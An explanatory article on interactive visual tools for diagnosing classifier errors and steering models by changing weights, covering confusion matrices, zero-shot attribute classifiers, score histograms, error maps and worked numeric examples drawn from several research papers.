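# Interactive visual tools for finding a classifier's errors and correcting them by changing its weights

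## What a classifier's weights are and how a person can change them

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph or an email, to one of a fixed list of classes. Most classifiers learn to do this from labelled examples, and when one keeps making mistakes, the usual remedy is to collect more examples and train it again. Another approach is visual analytics, in which a person carries out an analysis using linked interactive displays while a program computes what the displays show. Some of these tools show where a classifier goes wrong and let the person change how much a particular piece of evidence counts. Deliberately changing a model's behaviour in this way, with or without retraining, is called steering.

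*Visually Analyzing and Steering Zero Shot Learning* (Sahoo and Berger, 2020) gives an example in which an analyst wants to know how well a classifier will recognize sheep and horses, although it trained on no photographs of either. The analyst looks at its errors on three similar animals from its training (moose, ox and deer) and finds that in many of them the classifier gave too high a value for the attribute "brown". The classifier's table of animal properties lists horses as browner than sheep, so it will probably mistake a sheep for a horse if it overestimates how brown the sheep is. The analyst therefore lowers the weight of "brown", and also that of "tail", for which the values are too high in some errors and too low in others. The program then trains the classifier again with the new weights.

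The classifier may also rely on "brown" to recognize some other animal. Sahoo and Berger acknowledge that a gain for one class may reduce accuracy for another. Judging that risk requires knowing what the lowered weight multiplies.

### How a linear classifier reaches an answer

The simplest classifier with weights is a linear one. It starts from features, which are measured or learned quantities, such as how brown a picture is or how often a word occurs in an email. For each class it multiplies every feature by a number, adds up the products and adds one constant. The sum is the score of that class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. In symbols:

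$$z(x) = Wf(x) + b$$

Here x is the input and f(x) is its list of features. W is a table of numbers with one row per class and one column per feature, b holds one constant per class, and z(x) is the resulting list of scores.

Take an invented classifier with three classes and two features:

| Class | Weight on "brown" | Weight on "woolly" | Constant b |
|---|---|---|---|
| horse | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
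| sheep | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| ox | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

A photograph of a muddy sheep has the feature values 0.9 for "brown" and 0.6 for "woolly". The horse score is 2.0 × 0.9 = 1.8. The sheep score is 0.5 × 0.9 + 2.0 × 0.6 = 1.65, and the ox score is 1.3. The classifier wrongly labels the photograph "horse" because the horse score is the highest, though only 0.15 above the sheep score.

*Balancing the Scales* (2025), a paper on learning from uneven data, defines the margin as the score of the true class minus the highest score among the other classes. A positive margin means the prediction is correct, a negative one means it is wrong, and the size shows by how much. For the muddy sheep, the margin is 1.65 − 1.8 = −0.15. Lowering the horse row's weight on "brown" from 2.0 to 1.8 reduces the horse score to 1.62 and raises the margin to +0.03, so the classifier now labels the photograph a sheep.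 But the same edit lowers the horse score of every photograph, including those of horses, by 0.2 times that photograph's brownness.

Most modern neural networks that classify end in a linear step, although the networks as a whole are not linear. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021) divides a deep network into a long computation that turns the input into features and a final layer that combines those features into scores. The formula above describes the final layer, and f(x) stands for everything before it. *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming* (Ropinski and Kranz, 2026) uses the same notation. One of its image networks has 2,048 features and 30 classes, so the final layer holds 30 × 2,048 weights and 30 constants, 61,470 numbers in all.

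Nobody can look through that many numbers and spot the bad one, and even a single weight can be hard to judge. A lecture in Stanford CS231n (2025), a course on computer vision, illustrates the linear formula with a four-pixel image, where the "dog" row has a weight of 1.3 on the second pixel. Knowing about dogs doesn't help a person decide whether 1.3 is too high, though someone who knows about sheep could judge a weight on "brown". Changing weights by hand therefore requires features that people can name, or at least few enough features that people can work out what each one responds to. Wong and colleagues took the second approach, refitting the final layer so that each class in a large image collection used about 20 features instead of 2,048, which slightly reduced accuracy.

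### Counting the errors

A margin describes one photograph. The standard display for a whole test set is the confusion matrix, a grid of counts. In *EnsembleMatrix* (Talbot, Lee and colleagues, 2009), each row is a true class and each column is a predicted class, though other authors swap the two. The diagonal cells count correct predictions, and every other cell counts one kind of mistake. In the paper's example with handwritten digits, the classifier often mistakes 3 for 8 and 8 for 3, while its errors on 5 are spread over many digits. A single accuracy figure doesn't show this difference, which matters to anyone trying to correct the classifier.

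Suppose the animal classifier gives these results on 100 test photographs:

| True class | Predicted horse | Predicted sheep | Predicted ox |
|---|---|---|---|
| horse (80 photographs) | 76 | 2 | 2 |
| sheep (10 photographs) | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| ox (10 photographs) | 1 | 0 | 9 |

Overall accuracy is the share of all photographs on the diagonal, which is 76 + 4 + 9 out of 100, or 89%. Per-class accuracy is the same share within one row, which is 95% for horses, 40% for sheep and 90% for oxen. The mean of those three figures is 75%. It differs from overall accuracy because horses make up four fifths of the test set and so count for most of the overall figure.

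Now suppose an edit makes the classifier label three more sheep correctly and four more horses incorrectly. Overall accuracy falls from 89% to 88%, but the mean of the per-class accuracies rises from 75% to a little over 83%. An analyst could use the same seven photographs to report truthfully that the edit did slight harm or that it helped a great deal.

Class sizes in real collections differ enough for this to matter. Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Learning*, assembled 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal, including 1,645 of horses and 100 of moles. Getting every mole wrong instead of right would lower a classifier's overall accuracy by less than 0.3 percentage points, but its per-class mean by 2 points. Xian and colleagues chose the per-class mean because they wanted good performance on rare classes to count. The practice spread slowly. *From Classical to Generalized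 Zero-Shot Learning* (2018) reports overall accuracy alongside the per-class mean because most earlier papers in the field had used it. The per-class mean is also called "balanced accuracy" and "macro recall", and *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) criticizes authors who mention "macro" metrics or "imbalanced" data for rarely explaining what they mean. Any claim that steering improved a classifier should therefore specify which accuracy improved.

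### Recognising an animal without photographs of it

The classifier in the sheep-and-horse case is a zero-shot classifier, which means it has to recognise classes for which it had no labelled training examples. Researchers call these unseen classes, and they call the classes with training examples seen classes. Every class is described by its attributes, which are properties people can name, such as "brown" or "has a tail", and these descriptions connect the seen classes to the unseen ones.

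For the animal collection, the descriptions form a class-attribute table with 50 rows, one per animal, and 85 columns, one per attribute. Each cell holds a number for how strongly the animal has the attribute. According to the dataset page of ISTA (2017), the Austrian research institute that hosts the photographs, the table comes from a 1991 article in the journal *Cognitive Science*. Because the photographs date from 2016, the "brown" entry for sheep describes sheep in general rather than the sheep in these pictures, and a dark-fleeced sheep will match the sheep row poorly.

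To classify a photograph, the program turns it into 85 numbers, one per attribute, and then picks the candidate class whose row in the table fits them best. Sahoo and Berger measure the fit by multiplying each predicted attribute value by the table's entry for that attribute and adding up the products. This is the linear formula with the class-attribute table in place of W and no constant b. People wrote the table's numbers beforehand, so training doesn't set them as it sets W in an ordinary classifier, and shapes only the part that turns pictures into attribute values. The method can therefore recognize a leopard without having trained on leopard photographs. Someone adds a row for "leopard", and the network applies what it learned about paws and four-leggedness from bobcats and Siamese cats.

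The network's value for an attribute such as "brown" matches the picture imperfectly, partly because of the training method. Some older systems trained a separate detector for each attribute. Sahoo and Berger use a later approach that trains the whole network so that the correct seen class scores higher than the others by a set margin. This training does not require the "brown" value to match the colour in the picture, as long as the correct class scores highest.

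A class is also unseen only if it was absent from the data used to train the network that computes the features. Most of these systems use a network already trained on ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled images. Xian and colleagues found that six of the ten "unseen" animals in the standard test, including the leopard and the giant panda, were among the ImageNet classes used to train that network, and that all methods scored higher on such animals. They made a new split between seen and unseen animals that removed this overlap. One of the stronger methods scored 80.3% on the old split and 62.5% on the new one. The two splits test different animals, so the overlap may not account for the whole drop.

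In the strict form of zero-shot learning, the program chooses only among unseen classes. Xian and colleagues consider it more realistic to let the program choose among both seen and unseen classes, which is called generalized zero-shot learning.

### Three things called weights

The word "weight" has three meanings in this literature, and they differ in what a change does and in whether training follows.

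An attribute weight, or feature weight, is a number that a person sets to control how much one attribute or feature counts. In Sahoo and Berger's tool, every attribute starts at 1 and each click lowers it by 0.1. The weight multiplies that attribute's contribution to the score of every class. In the invented example, a weight of 0.8 on "brown" scales the whole "brown" column. The muddy sheep's horse score drops to 1.44, its sheep score to 1.56 and its ox score to 1.12, so sheep has the highest score.

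Sahoo and Berger retrain the model after an analyst changes a weight. If the analyst halves the weight of "brown", the scoring formula allows the network to restore the old scores by learning to output "brown" values twice as large. Whether training does this to any degree has to be tested, so a weight of 0.5 may not halve an attribute's influence after retraining.

Text classifiers can avoid the problem. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) presents EluciDebug, a program that sorts messages into folders by the words in them. It uses naive Bayes, which estimates from word counts how probable each word is in each folder. In logarithms, this model also has the form Wf(x) + b, where f(x) is the message's word counts, W holds the logarithms of the word probabilities, and b reflects how full each folder is. When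 a user drags the bar for "canadian" upwards in the hockey folder, the program adds imaginary occurrences of "canadian" to the real ones. Because the model is little more than these counts, the program can recompute it and show the new predictions immediately, without a separate training run. Raising one word's probability still slightly lowers all the others in that folder, because they must sum to one.

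Some weights apply to a whole classifier in an ensemble, which is a set of classifiers whose scores a program combines into one answer. In EnsembleMatrix, a tool by Talbot and colleagues, the user sets each classifier's weight with a slider. The tool multiplies each classifier's list of class scores by its weight and adds the lists together. This doesn't retrain the classifiers, so the user can reduce a bad classifier's influence but can't fix the classifier itself.

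A neural network's weights are its parameters, which training normally sets. They include the entries of W and b in the final layer and the parameters that compute f(x). A person or a program can also overwrite them directly, and Ropinski and Kranz study language-model agents that do this. No training follows such an edit, so the new value stays as set. The effect depends on which weight is changed. Editing one entry of W, as in the change from 2.0 to 1.8 above, changes how one feature contributes to one class's score. Editing a parameter deeper in the network may change the features themselves, and therefore the scores of all classes.

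### Inspecting, tracing, editing, checking

The tools support much the same working cycle, whichever kind of weight they expose. The person inspects the errors, traces them to features or attributes, edits a weight and checks the result, then usually repeats the cycle. In EluciDebug, a user opens a message in the wrong folder and sees the words behind the prediction, with the words that contributed more drawn larger. The user adds, removes or re-weights a word. Green and red arrows then mark every figure that rose or fell, and a grey background marks each message whose predicted folder has just changed. Kulesza and colleagues included unlimited undo because earlier studies had shown that users' corrections can make predictions worse.

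Checking is the hardest step to do properly because it needs labels that the person often does not have. Participants in the EluciDebug experiment began with 10 labelled messages and 1,185 unlabelled ones. A grey background shows that the prediction for an unlabelled message has changed, but the user has to read the message to judge whether the new prediction is better. Sahoo and Berger's analyst does not even have photographs of sheep or horses to look at and must judge the edit from other animals. Researchers who evaluate such tools rely on held-out data, which are labelled examples that neither the training nor the person editing has used. Ropinski and Kranz use held-out images to count both the errors that an edit corrects and its side effects, the changes in predictions that it was not meant to touch. Their editors work from only five or eight example images per request and have a fixed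 number of attempts, because unlimited attempts would let them make edits that work on those images and few others.

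## How the tools display misclassifications

Before correcting a classifier, an analyst has to choose which errors to work on, and that choice depends heavily on how the tool groups them. An analyst can easily see a cluster of errors in one display and miss it in another built from the same data. Most displays need only each test example's true class, predicted class and classifier scores, though some also use the features.

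### Confusion matrices

*Neo* (Görtler, Hohman and colleagues, 2022) makes the confusion matrix interactive, so the analyst can renormalize the counts, nest classes inside larger ones and add summary measures beside the grid.

Renormalizing means dividing each cell by the total of its row or of its column, and the choice can make the same error look large or small. In the invented animal test, the classifier labelled 6 of the 10 sheep "horse". Dividing by the row total gives 60%, the share of sheep mistaken for horses, which is the worst error in the grid. Dividing by the column total gives 7%, because the classifier predicted "horse" 83 times and was usually right. The column figure helps show how far to trust the label "horse", but an analyst who looked only at that figure would probably not try to correct the sheep errors.

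Nesting makes a large matrix readable but also hides errors. If the analyst groups horse, sheep and ox into "hoofed animals", all 11 test errors disappear and the accuracy becomes 100%.

Some text classifiers have so many classes that even an interactive grid is awkward to use. *Visual Analytics for Fine-grained Text Classification Models and Datasets* (Battogtokh, Xing and colleagues, 2024) cites a collection of banking queries with 77 classes, for which the full matrix would have 5,929 cells. The paper's tool, SemLa, lists the confused pairs in a table that the analyst can sort by frequency. Sorting by frequency brings back the problem of class size, because a classifier can mislabel every example of a rare class and those errors can still appear far down the list.

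The confusion matrix doesn't work when one example can have several labels. Suppose a photograph shows a horse and a dog, and the classifier predicts "sheep, cat, dog". These labels don't determine whether it mistook the horse for a sheep or a cat, so the error has no obvious cell in the matrix. *MLMC* (2025) presents a tool for such cases that compares classifiers label by label and example by example instead of using a matrix.

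### Scores for each class

A confusion matrix counts errors without showing how confident the classifier was in each one. *Squares* (Ren, Amershi and colleagues, 2016) gives each class a histogram of its prediction scores, built from small boxes that each represent one example. The analyst can see whether a class's errors are concentrated at high or low scores and can open the examples behind them. This helps the analyst choose what to correct, because a small change of weight may fix an error with a margin just below zero but will rarely fix one with a large negative margin.

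In a controlled experiment by Ren and colleagues, practitioners judged a classifier's performance faster and more accurately with the Squares display than with a confusion matrix. The experiment didn't test whether they went on to build better classifiers.

A score of 0.99 means that the classifier is right 99% of the time only if someone has checked that its scores match its success rate. The margin between the winning class and its closest rival also depends on the other classes' scores. A winning score of 0.50 leads by 0.45 if ten rivals have 0.05 each, but by only 0.01 if one rival has 0.49. Squares can also draw an example's scores for all classes as a line, which shows the margin for that example.

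### Errors grouped by the features behind them

Scores don't show why a classifier made an error. In *A Workflow for Visual Diagnostics of Binary Classifiers using Instance-Level Explanations* (2017), Krause, Dasgupta and colleagues look for reasons by grouping examples according to the features that decided their predictions. They worked with a doctor and a machine-learning expert at a New York hospital on a classifier that uses the drugs a patient receives in the emergency room to predict whether the hospital will admit the patient. Staff can then prepare a bed early.

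For each patient, the program deletes drugs from the record one at a time, always picking the one whose removal moves the score most, until the prediction flips. The deleted drugs are the "explanation" of that prediction. Patients with the same explanation share a row, which shows how many predictions were right and wrong. The row also shows an odds ratio, which is the odds of admission in this group divided by the odds among all the other patients. A ratio near 1 means that these drugs barely help predict who will be admitted.

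In the first data set, which covered 5,980 patients, the most common explanation was sodium chloride, the salt solution in a drip. The hospital had admitted 99 of the 313 patients in that row (32%), compared with 28% of patients overall, so the classifier was using a drug that carried almost no information. The row for a contrast medium, which doctors give before a scan, was also a problem. Whether the patient stays depends on the result of the scan, which was not in the data. For patients who received nothing else, changing the weight of the contrast medium could only exchange missed admissions for false alarms, or the reverse.

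A second, larger data set from the hospital shows that a classifier can have respectable accuracy and still fail on a subgroup. The hospital had admitted 20% of the 123,664 patients in the test set, so a program that predicted no admissions would be 80% accurate. Krause and colleagues instead used the AUC, which is the chance that the classifier scores a random admitted patient above a random patient who went home. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Their neural network had an AUC of 0.80 on the first data set but only 0.68 on this one.

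A confusion matrix would show that the network missed many admissions, but not which patients it missed. The score histogram showed that many patients had the same score. The team looked up that score in the list of explanations and found 62,776 patients with no recorded medication. The network predicted "not admitted" for all of them and was wrong about 11,394, who made up 46% of all the patients the hospital had admitted. These errors are easy to overlook because the network's accuracy within the group was still 82%.

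Changing the feature weights can't correct these errors because these patients all have the same input, a list of zeros. In a linear classifier, the weights would multiply those zeros and leave only the constant. A neural network must also give identical inputs identical scores. Any edit that corrected the missed admissions would therefore turn the 51,382 correct predictions for this group into errors.

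Krause and colleagues suspected a recording fault in the patients with no recorded medication. Excluding these patients brought the AUC back to 0.80, but it would not improve predictions for new patients who arrive without recorded medication. The team kept the group in for the rest of the analysis. Adding the final diagnoses raised the AUC to 0.88, but doctors decide on admission at about the time they settle the diagnosis, so the prediction came too late to shorten waits much. The team concluded that the weaker classifier, with medication alone, was more useful in practice.

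The explanations describe how the classifier responds when a drug is removed from the record, which may have nothing to do with the drug's medical effect. When no single deletion changes the score, the program picks one at random. One row can also contain opposite predictions, as the sodium chloride row did, because the same drug can affect the prediction differently depending on what else the patient received. The method works only with two classes and with features that people understand. Single features of an image network usually mean little to people. Sahoo and Berger avoid this problem by charting errors for each named attribute.

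### Two classifiers on the same examples

Another way to find suspicious errors is to look for misclassified examples that a second classifier gets right. Two confusion matrices side by side, as in EnsembleMatrix, don't identify these examples, because two classifiers can make the same number of mistakes on different examples.

*Manifold* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018), a tool developed at Uber, plots individual examples as points. Each plot compares two classifiers on one class. A point's horizontal position is the first classifier's score, and its vertical position is the second's. A score is positive if the classifier predicted that class and negative if it predicted another. Points are blue if they truly belong to the class and red otherwise.

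In their demonstration the task is to recognize the author of a passage from a horror story: Edgar Allan Poe, Mary Shelley or H. P. Lovecraft. For the class "Lovecraft", the four corners of the plot mean the following:

| Corner | Who predicts Lovecraft | Blue points | Red points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper right | both | both right | both wrong |
| Upper left | only the second | only the second right | second wrong |
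| Lower left | neither | both wrong | both right to reject Lovecraft |
| Lower right | only the first | only the first right | first wrong |

A data scientist built twelve classifiers and compared the best, a neural network, with a naive Bayes classifier that used word counts. In the first display, she selected the red points at the lower right, which were passages, mostly by Poe, that the network had confidently but wrongly attributed to Lovecraft. A second display compared the words in these passages with those in each author's work. "Old" was the most frequent word in the selection and was also very common in Lovecraft's work, which suggested removing it or lowering its weight.

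That is a plausible lead, but it is far from a correction. The network has no single weight for "old" that someone could reduce, as the word-count classifiers do, because it reads each word as a list of learned numbers and processes the passage in sequence. The selection also contains only errors, so it doesn't show how often "old" helps the network recognize real Lovecraft. The scientist would need to know that to judge the edit, and the word's frequency in Lovecraft's stories suggests that it may help quite often. Zhang and colleagues warn that an explanation found this way may not be the cause, and that the analyst has to retrain and test to find out. They report no such test for "old", but they do report one in a separate example on predicting bicycle rentals, where new features based on the selected errors reduced the error measure from 0.357 to 0.341.

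The plot can also make two classifiers appear to agree when they chose different authors. If a passage is by Poe, and one classifier chooses Shelley while the other chooses Lovecraft, both have rejected the right author, so the point lands at the lower left of Poe's plot, where the tool treats the two as agreeing. Thousands of overlapping points can also hide a cluster of errors, so Zhang and colleagues added outlines around dense areas. Ten practitioners at the company gave feedback and liked having both classifiers in one picture, though two of the data scientists were confused at first by what looked like negative probabilities.

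*Boxer* (2020) supports more general comparisons by letting the analyst select and combine sets of examples. For instance, the analyst can intersect two classifiers' errors to find the examples that both get wrong. Those errors may well come from a wrong label or a missing feature, so changing the weights of just one classifier is probably not the right fix.

### Maps of the data

All the displays so far require the true class of at least some examples. With unlabelled data, an analyst can only look for predictions that seem out of place. *AnchorViz* (Chen, Suh and colleagues, 2018) supports this search with a map that the analyst arranges. Someone building a classifier for recipe pages, for example, might drag a few restaurant menus to the edge of a circle to make an "anchor". Pages with similar words then move towards it. If the classifier predicts "recipe" for one of them, that page is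 worth checking, because it may be a misclassified caterer's page.

The position of page i is a weighted average of the anchors' positions:

$$p(i) = \sum_k \frac{s_k(i)}{\sum_j s_j(i)}\, v_k$$

Here v_k is the position of anchor k, and s_k(i) is the similarity between the words of page i and those of the pages in anchor k. The division keeps every page inside the circle, but the map then shows only relative similarity. If a catering anchor is at the left edge and a menu anchor at the right, a page with similarities of 0.8 to catering and 0.6 to menus lands 14% of the way from the centre to the catering anchor. A page with similarities of 0.10 and 0.02 lands 67% of the way there, although it has almost nothing in common with the catering pages. Dissimilar pages can also land on the same spot.

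Chen and colleagues tested the tool with 16 employees of a large software company, who had 20 minutes to find errors in a classifier for cooking pages. The researchers had deliberately damaged the classifier by removing 25 of its 37 features. The damaged classifier labeled all its training pages correctly but only 75.8% of the test pages. The researchers were mainly interested in "feature blindness" errors, which persist even after the misclassified page is added to the training data, because the classifier has no feature for the concept involved.

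All but one of the participants found errors caused by feature blindness at a higher rate than any of the automatic methods for picking pages. Uncertainty sampling, one of those methods, picks pages whose scores lie near the borderline. Nearly half of its picks were errors, but only 8.7% were cases of feature blindness.

When the researchers added the pages that each participant had found to the training data, the resulting classifiers all improved on the test pages and beat uncertainty sampling. Although the participants were good at finding interesting errors, only three of the 16 classifiers beat random sampling. The comparison is rough, because the automatic methods supplied 50 pages each while the participants' totals varied widely, and because the researchers restored all 37 features before retraining. The test pages also contained no insect recipes, so discovering that the classifier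 failed to recognise them could not improve a participant's result. In a follow-up also titled *AnchorViz*, Suh, Ghorashi and colleagues (2019) found that early in training the tool helped people reach comparable classifiers with fewer labels than uncertainty sampling and keyword search.

Other tools leave the arrangement to an algorithm. SemLa places texts from all classes on one map, using the numbers that the language model computes for them, so that similar classes appear near each other. Any such map has to distort some distances, because a flat surface can hold at most three points that are all equally far from one another. Ten equally distinct classes therefore can't all appear equally far apart on a screen.

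A popular algorithm for these maps is t-SNE, short for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding. It converts the distances between examples into probabilities that one would pick another as its neighbour. It then moves the points around the plane until the neighbour probabilities there match the originals as closely as possible. The penalty is heavy for pulling true neighbours apart and light for most other mistakes, with consequences for anyone reading the map:

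- The distance between two separate clusters means very little.
- The size of a cluster means little too, because the algorithm adjusts its idea of "near" to the local density, and so it spreads out tight groups and shrinks loose ones.
- A setting called perplexity, roughly the number of neighbours that count, changes the picture, and low values can produce clumps in purely random data.

A misclassified photograph of a sheep may appear in the middle of the map's horse cluster and look impossible to correct, even though its margin is only slightly negative. The map helps the analyst find the photograph, but the analyst should then check its margin and its nearest neighbours in the original features, and see whether the cluster still appears when the map is rerun with different settings.

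### Tools for language models

Several recent systems apply the same ideas to language models, where the error may lie in a chain of reasoning. *VeriLLMed* (Xiang, Mao and colleagues, April 2026) inspects a medical language model on 530 multiple-choice diagnosis questions. Choosing among fixed answers resembles classification, and the tool shows overall accuracy, but its main displays concern the model's written reasoning. The tool turns that reasoning into a path through a biomedical knowledge graph, a large network of diseases, symptoms and the relations between them, and compares it with a reference path built from the graph. It then sorts the differences into missing concepts, medically invalid relations and branches that can't lead to the right diagnosis.

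VeriLLMed's graph-based reference helps developers who lack the medical training to judge the reasoning themselves. But a sound argument could count as an error if the graph doesn't contain it. The written reasoning may also differ from the computation that produced the answer. VeriLLMed has no equivalent of a row of W, and it gives developers a hypothesis about what to improve.

*DECODE* is even further from displaying misclassifications. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) use it to check the descriptions that language models write for the internal features of other language models. Nobody has correct descriptions to compare these with, so the check relies on whether three independently generated descriptions agree and how they score on three automatic measures. In a case study with 16,384 features, experts sorted the failures into bad descriptions and bad features. A bad feature might respond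 to unrelated texts, or two features might divide mathematical vocabulary in no sensible way. The distinction matters for steering because a person who changes a feature based on its label relies on that label being right.

### How often a display leads to a change

*Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics* (Xing, Beaucamp and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 184 systems presented between 2016 and 2025 at IEEE VIS, the main visualization conference. Classification was the most common task, at 43.5%. Both the displays and the controls were mainly for evaluating trained models, with much less support for preparing data or setting up training.

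The survey also recorded how users acted on what they saw. In 60.3% of the papers, they acted through the system, such as by adjusting a feature or correcting a label. In another 12.5%, they acted outside it, typically by writing code. Another 12% of the papers only envisioned an action, and 15.2% reported none. Among the 118 systems that supported model development, the most common actions were adjusting hyperparameters, the settings that govern training (39 cases), and modifying features (28). The survey puts these 118 systems at 80% of its sample in one place, but 118 of 184 is 64%, the share it reports elsewhere for systems devoted to development.

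The survey's counts don't justify Xing and colleagues' description of their findings as "unequivocal evidence" of the merits of visual analytics in machine learning. The survey's 24 categories cover the model, the display, the controls and the user's action, but they don't include accuracy before and after the action, or what someone would have achieved without the tool. A system whose users made their classifier worse would still count towards the 60.3% if its paper described what they changed.

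## Tracing errors to attributes and judging the risk for unseen classes

When a zero-shot classifier mistakes an ox for a deer, an analyst can calculate how much each attribute contributed to the mistake. Sahoo and Berger built their tool around this calculation. They also use it to anticipate errors on animals absent from the training photographs, though for those animals it can only support a guess.

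### Splitting an error into attributes

With f(x) for the network's attribute values and z_y for the row of class y in the class-attribute table, the classifier's score for that class is

$$s(x, y) = f(x) \cdot z_y = \sum_k f_k(x)\, z_{y,k}$$

where k runs over the attributes. In an error, the wrong class's lead over the true one is the margin with the sign reversed. Both scores are sums over the same attributes, so the lead splits into one term per attribute:

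$$p_k = f_k(x)\,(z_{\text{wrong},k} - z_{\text{true},k})$$

A positive term helped the wrong class, and a negative one helped the true class. Take an invented classifier with three attributes that labels a photograph of an ox "deer":

| Attribute | Ox row (true class) | Deer row (predicted class) | Network's value | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| brown | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | +0.32 |
| strong | 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.2 | +0.10 |
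| tail | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.21 |

The term for "brown" is 0.8 × (0.9 − 0.5) = +0.32. "Strong" also helped the deer, because a negative value lowers each class's score in proportion to how strong the class is, and the ox is stronger. "Tail" helped the ox. The three terms add up to 0.21, which is the deer's score of 0.85 minus the ox's 0.64.

The tool labels a positive term an overprediction if the network's value is above zero and an underprediction if it is below zero. For each animal and attribute, it sums the two kinds separately over all of that animal's errors, adjusting for animals that have more photographs. The main view gives each attribute a row, with red bars to the right for overpredictions and blue bars to the left for underpredictions. The bars of all selected animals are stacked end to end. Hovering over a bar lists the wrong classes behind it, which shows whether the misclassified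 oxen were mostly classified as deer or spread over several animals.

### What an "overprediction" is

These labels depend on the sign of the network's value and on which class has the larger entry in the table, not on whether the value was too high or too low for the animal in the photograph.

Suppose the network had predicted a "brown" value of 0.5 for the ox, the same as in the ox row. The term would be 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.5) = +0.20, and the tool would count "brown" as overpredicted even though the prediction was correct. The deer would still score 0.09 higher than the ox.

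The labels can also miss a real underprediction. Suppose "brown" is 0.8 again but "strong" is 0.1, far below the ox's 0.9. The term for "strong" is 0.1 × (0.4 − 0.9) = −0.05, which is negative, so the tool shows no underprediction and draws no bar. But the low value caused the error, because the deer wins by 0.06 and the ox would have won by 0.34 if "strong" had its correct value of 0.9.

A little algebra separates the two things that the bars mix together:

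$$p_k = z_{\text{true},k}\,(z_{\text{wrong},k} - z_{\text{true},k}) + (f_k(x) - z_{\text{true},k})(z_{\text{wrong},k} - z_{\text{true},k})$$

The first part is what a network with perfect attribute values would contribute. The second comes from the network's deviation from the table. In the original ox example, the second part is 0.12 for "brown" and 0.55 for "strong". The network's mistake about strength contributed most to the error, yet the bar for "brown" is more than three times as long as the bar for "strong". A chart of the second part would better show an analyst which attributes the network gets wrong.

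For that chart, the analyst would first have to rescale the network's values, because training doesn't tie them to the table's scale. A network with all its values doubled would make the same predictions, but its deviations from the table would look quite different.

The problem arises because the dot product, the sum of products in the formula, favours classes with large entries. If one animal has the row (0.5, 0.4, 0.3) and another has (0.9, 0.6, 0.4), a network that reproduces the first row perfectly gives the right animal a score of 0.50 and the other 0.81. If all the rows have the same length (the square root of the sum of their squared entries), perfect values always give the true class at least as high a score as any other, though single terms can still be positive.

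So a long "brown" bar for moose, ox and deer may mean that the network exaggerates how brown they are, or that the table lists the animals the network confuses them with as browner.

An attribute's name also may not match what the network has learned. Jayaraman and Grauman (2014), in *Zero-Shot Recognition with Unreliable Attributes*, ask how a program shown pictures of furry brown bears could learn to tell "furry" from "brown". They also found that photographs often lack an attribute that the table assigns to the whole class, for example because something hides it, while the reverse was uncommon. A low "tail" value for a deer facing the camera may therefore be correct for that photograph, even though it differs from the table.

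### Hubs and the bias towards seen classes

Some errors have little to do with any single attribute. In zero-shot learning, a classifier can predict the same few classes for a large share of images, almost regardless of what the images show. Researchers call this hubness, and the classes hubs. *Improving zero-shot learning by mitigating the hubness problem* (2014) found strong hubness in a standard method that used regression to map each input into the space of class descriptions and then picked the nearest class.

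*Learning a Deep Embedding Model for Zero-Shot Learning* (2016) attributes hubness to ridge regression, the usual form of regression, which penalizes large weights and so shrinks its outputs towards zero. Classes with descriptions near zero then become the closest match for many images. Shigeto, Suzuki and colleagues (2015), in *Ridge Regression, Hubness, and Zero-Shot Learning*, reversed the mapping by projecting the class descriptions into the space of the images. They proved for a simple model of the data that this reduces hubness. It also improved accuracy in experiments on translating words and labelling images.

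The shrinkage explanation doesn't carry over directly to Sahoo and Berger's classifier. With a dot product, shrinking all the attribute values by the same factor leaves the order of the classes unchanged. But hubs can arise in another way. Let f̄ be the average of the network's attribute values over all images. The score of class y is then

$$f(x) \cdot z_y = \bar f \cdot z_y + (f(x) - \bar f) \cdot z_y$$

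The first part is the same for every image, like the constant b in a linear classifier. If the network's "brown" values are usually high, this part raises the score of every class with a large "brown" entry.

In the tool, errors from such an advantage would look like overpredictions of several attributes in many animals. A hub would appear repeatedly in the lists of wrong classes behind the bars. An analyst who finds the same wrong class behind the errors for moose, otters and bats should suspect that class before the attribute "brown".

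Bias towards seen classes is a separate problem. A classifier that can predict both seen and unseen classes tends to predict the ones it trained on. Rossi, Fiorentino and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Generalizability and robustness evaluation of attribute-based zero-shot learning*. On the animal photographs, the model TF-VAEGAN recognized 80.0% of the seen animals and 49.7% of the unseen ones.

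Sahoo and Berger's classifier chooses only among unseen classes at test time, so it can't label a sheep "moose", which is a training class. But the training animals can still distort the attribute values it gives the sheep. The survey *Recent Advances in Zero-shot Recognition* (2017) calls this projection domain shift. In its example, a mapping learned on animals such as zebras gives pigs attribute values far from those in the pig's description.

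### From moose, ox and deer to horses and sheep

To anticipate errors on unseen animals, the analyst starts with a map of all 50 animals, with the seen ones in blue and the unseen ones in red. The tool makes the map by applying t-SNE to the rows of the class-attribute table, without using the photographs. Animals that are close together on the map therefore have similar attributes, but the network may not treat their photographs as similar.

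When the analyst selects moose, ox and deer along with the nearby horse and sheep, the tool draws the table's values for horse and sheep down the middle of the main view, between the underpredictions and the overpredictions. For each attribute, it lays the smaller value over the larger so the difference is easy to see. If the analyst selects more than two unseen animals, a shade of grey shows how many of them share each attribute.

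Sorting the rows by underprediction brings up "strong" and "big". The table lists horses as stronger and bigger than sheep, so a network that underpredicts these attributes may mistake a horse for a sheep. Sorting by the summed values for horse and sheep brings up "brown". This suggests the opposite mistake, so the analyst lowers the weight of "brown".

The display gives no way to add up these opposing risks. For a photograph of a sheep, the horse's lead would be

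$$\sum_k f_k(x)\,(z_{\text{horse},k} - z_{\text{sheep},k})$$

The bars in the middle show the difference in brackets exactly. The analyst has to guess the network's values f_k(x) from its errors on other animals. The error bars are a poor substitute for these values because each one multiplies the network's value by the gap between two *seen* animals. In the invented example, a "brown" value of 0.8 and a gap of 0.4 between ox and deer gave a term of 0.32. If horse and sheep differed by only 0.1, the same value would contribute 0.08.

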